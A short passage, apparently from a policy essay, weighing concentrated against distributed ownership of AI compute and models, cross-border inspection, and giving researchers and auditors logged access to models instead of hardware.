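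The second arrangement protects better against a company trying to dominate everyone else, while the first makes it easier to prevent a small group from secretly misusing a model. Ten owners might also agree to exclude newcomers, or all fall under the same government. Spreading ownership across several countries would reduce these risks, but inspectors would then need each country's permission, and the governments that most need inspection might refuse.

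A government can reduce the conflict by sharing access instead of hardware. Researchers could use part of a large public cluster while its operator recorded who ran what, and auditors could examine a private company's best model without receiving a copy. Under both arrangements, whoever runs the machines can still turn users away and read those records.
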